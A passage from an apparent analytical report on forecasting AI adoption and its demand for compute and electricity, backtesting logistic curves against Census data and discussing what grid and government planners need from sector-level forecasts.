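Forecasters should test their methods on the past, using only data that existed at the time. The Census series allows a small test. Logistic curves fitted to AI use in mid-November 2025 and mid-April 2026 would have predicted 22.5 per cent for early October if the ceiling were 40 per cent, and 22.8 per cent if it were 100 per cent. Actual use was 24.6 per cent. Both predictions were too low because adoption sped up, and both missed by much more than the difference between them.

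Firms' own plans were more accurate over a similar period. In the winter of 2025–26, firms' answers implied that 22 per cent would be using AI within six months, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. From May to July, the Census figure for AI use was between 20.6 and 21.8 per cent. A forecaster could use such plans for the next six months and a curve for later years, but planning a power station requires looking much further ahead than six months.

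A test of the full forecast should score each input as well as the total, because errors in the inputs can cancel out, as they partly did in BCG's forecast for 2028. The forecast should also do better than simple alternatives, such as extrapolating the growth of chip sales. If it doesn't, the sector detail isn't helping to predict the total, though it may still show where the compute will go.

### Which decisions need it?

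A chip maker that can sell everything it makes has little immediate need for a forecast by sector. Grid planners need one more urgently, because a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that strained grids could delay about 20 per cent of planned data centre projects, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*.

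The IEA projects electricity use starting from server shipments, as its *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) explains. That works well for the next few years, when most servers will come from factories that already exist. For a line that opens in 2034, planners also need to know whether customers will still want the servers. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA says bottlenecks have made very fast growth in the near term less likely, but that energy-intensive uses of AI could raise demand further after 2030.

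Planners also need to know when and where people will use AI. Programmers' agents can work overnight, but a hospital's system has to respond during a consultation. Two regions with the same daily use could therefore need very different amounts of power at the busiest hour.

Governments that plan regional capacity face a similar problem. DSIT lists health care among the sectors that need to keep sensitive data in the country. A country will need more domestic data centres if most of its future demand comes from hospitals than if the same demand comes from advertising agencies.
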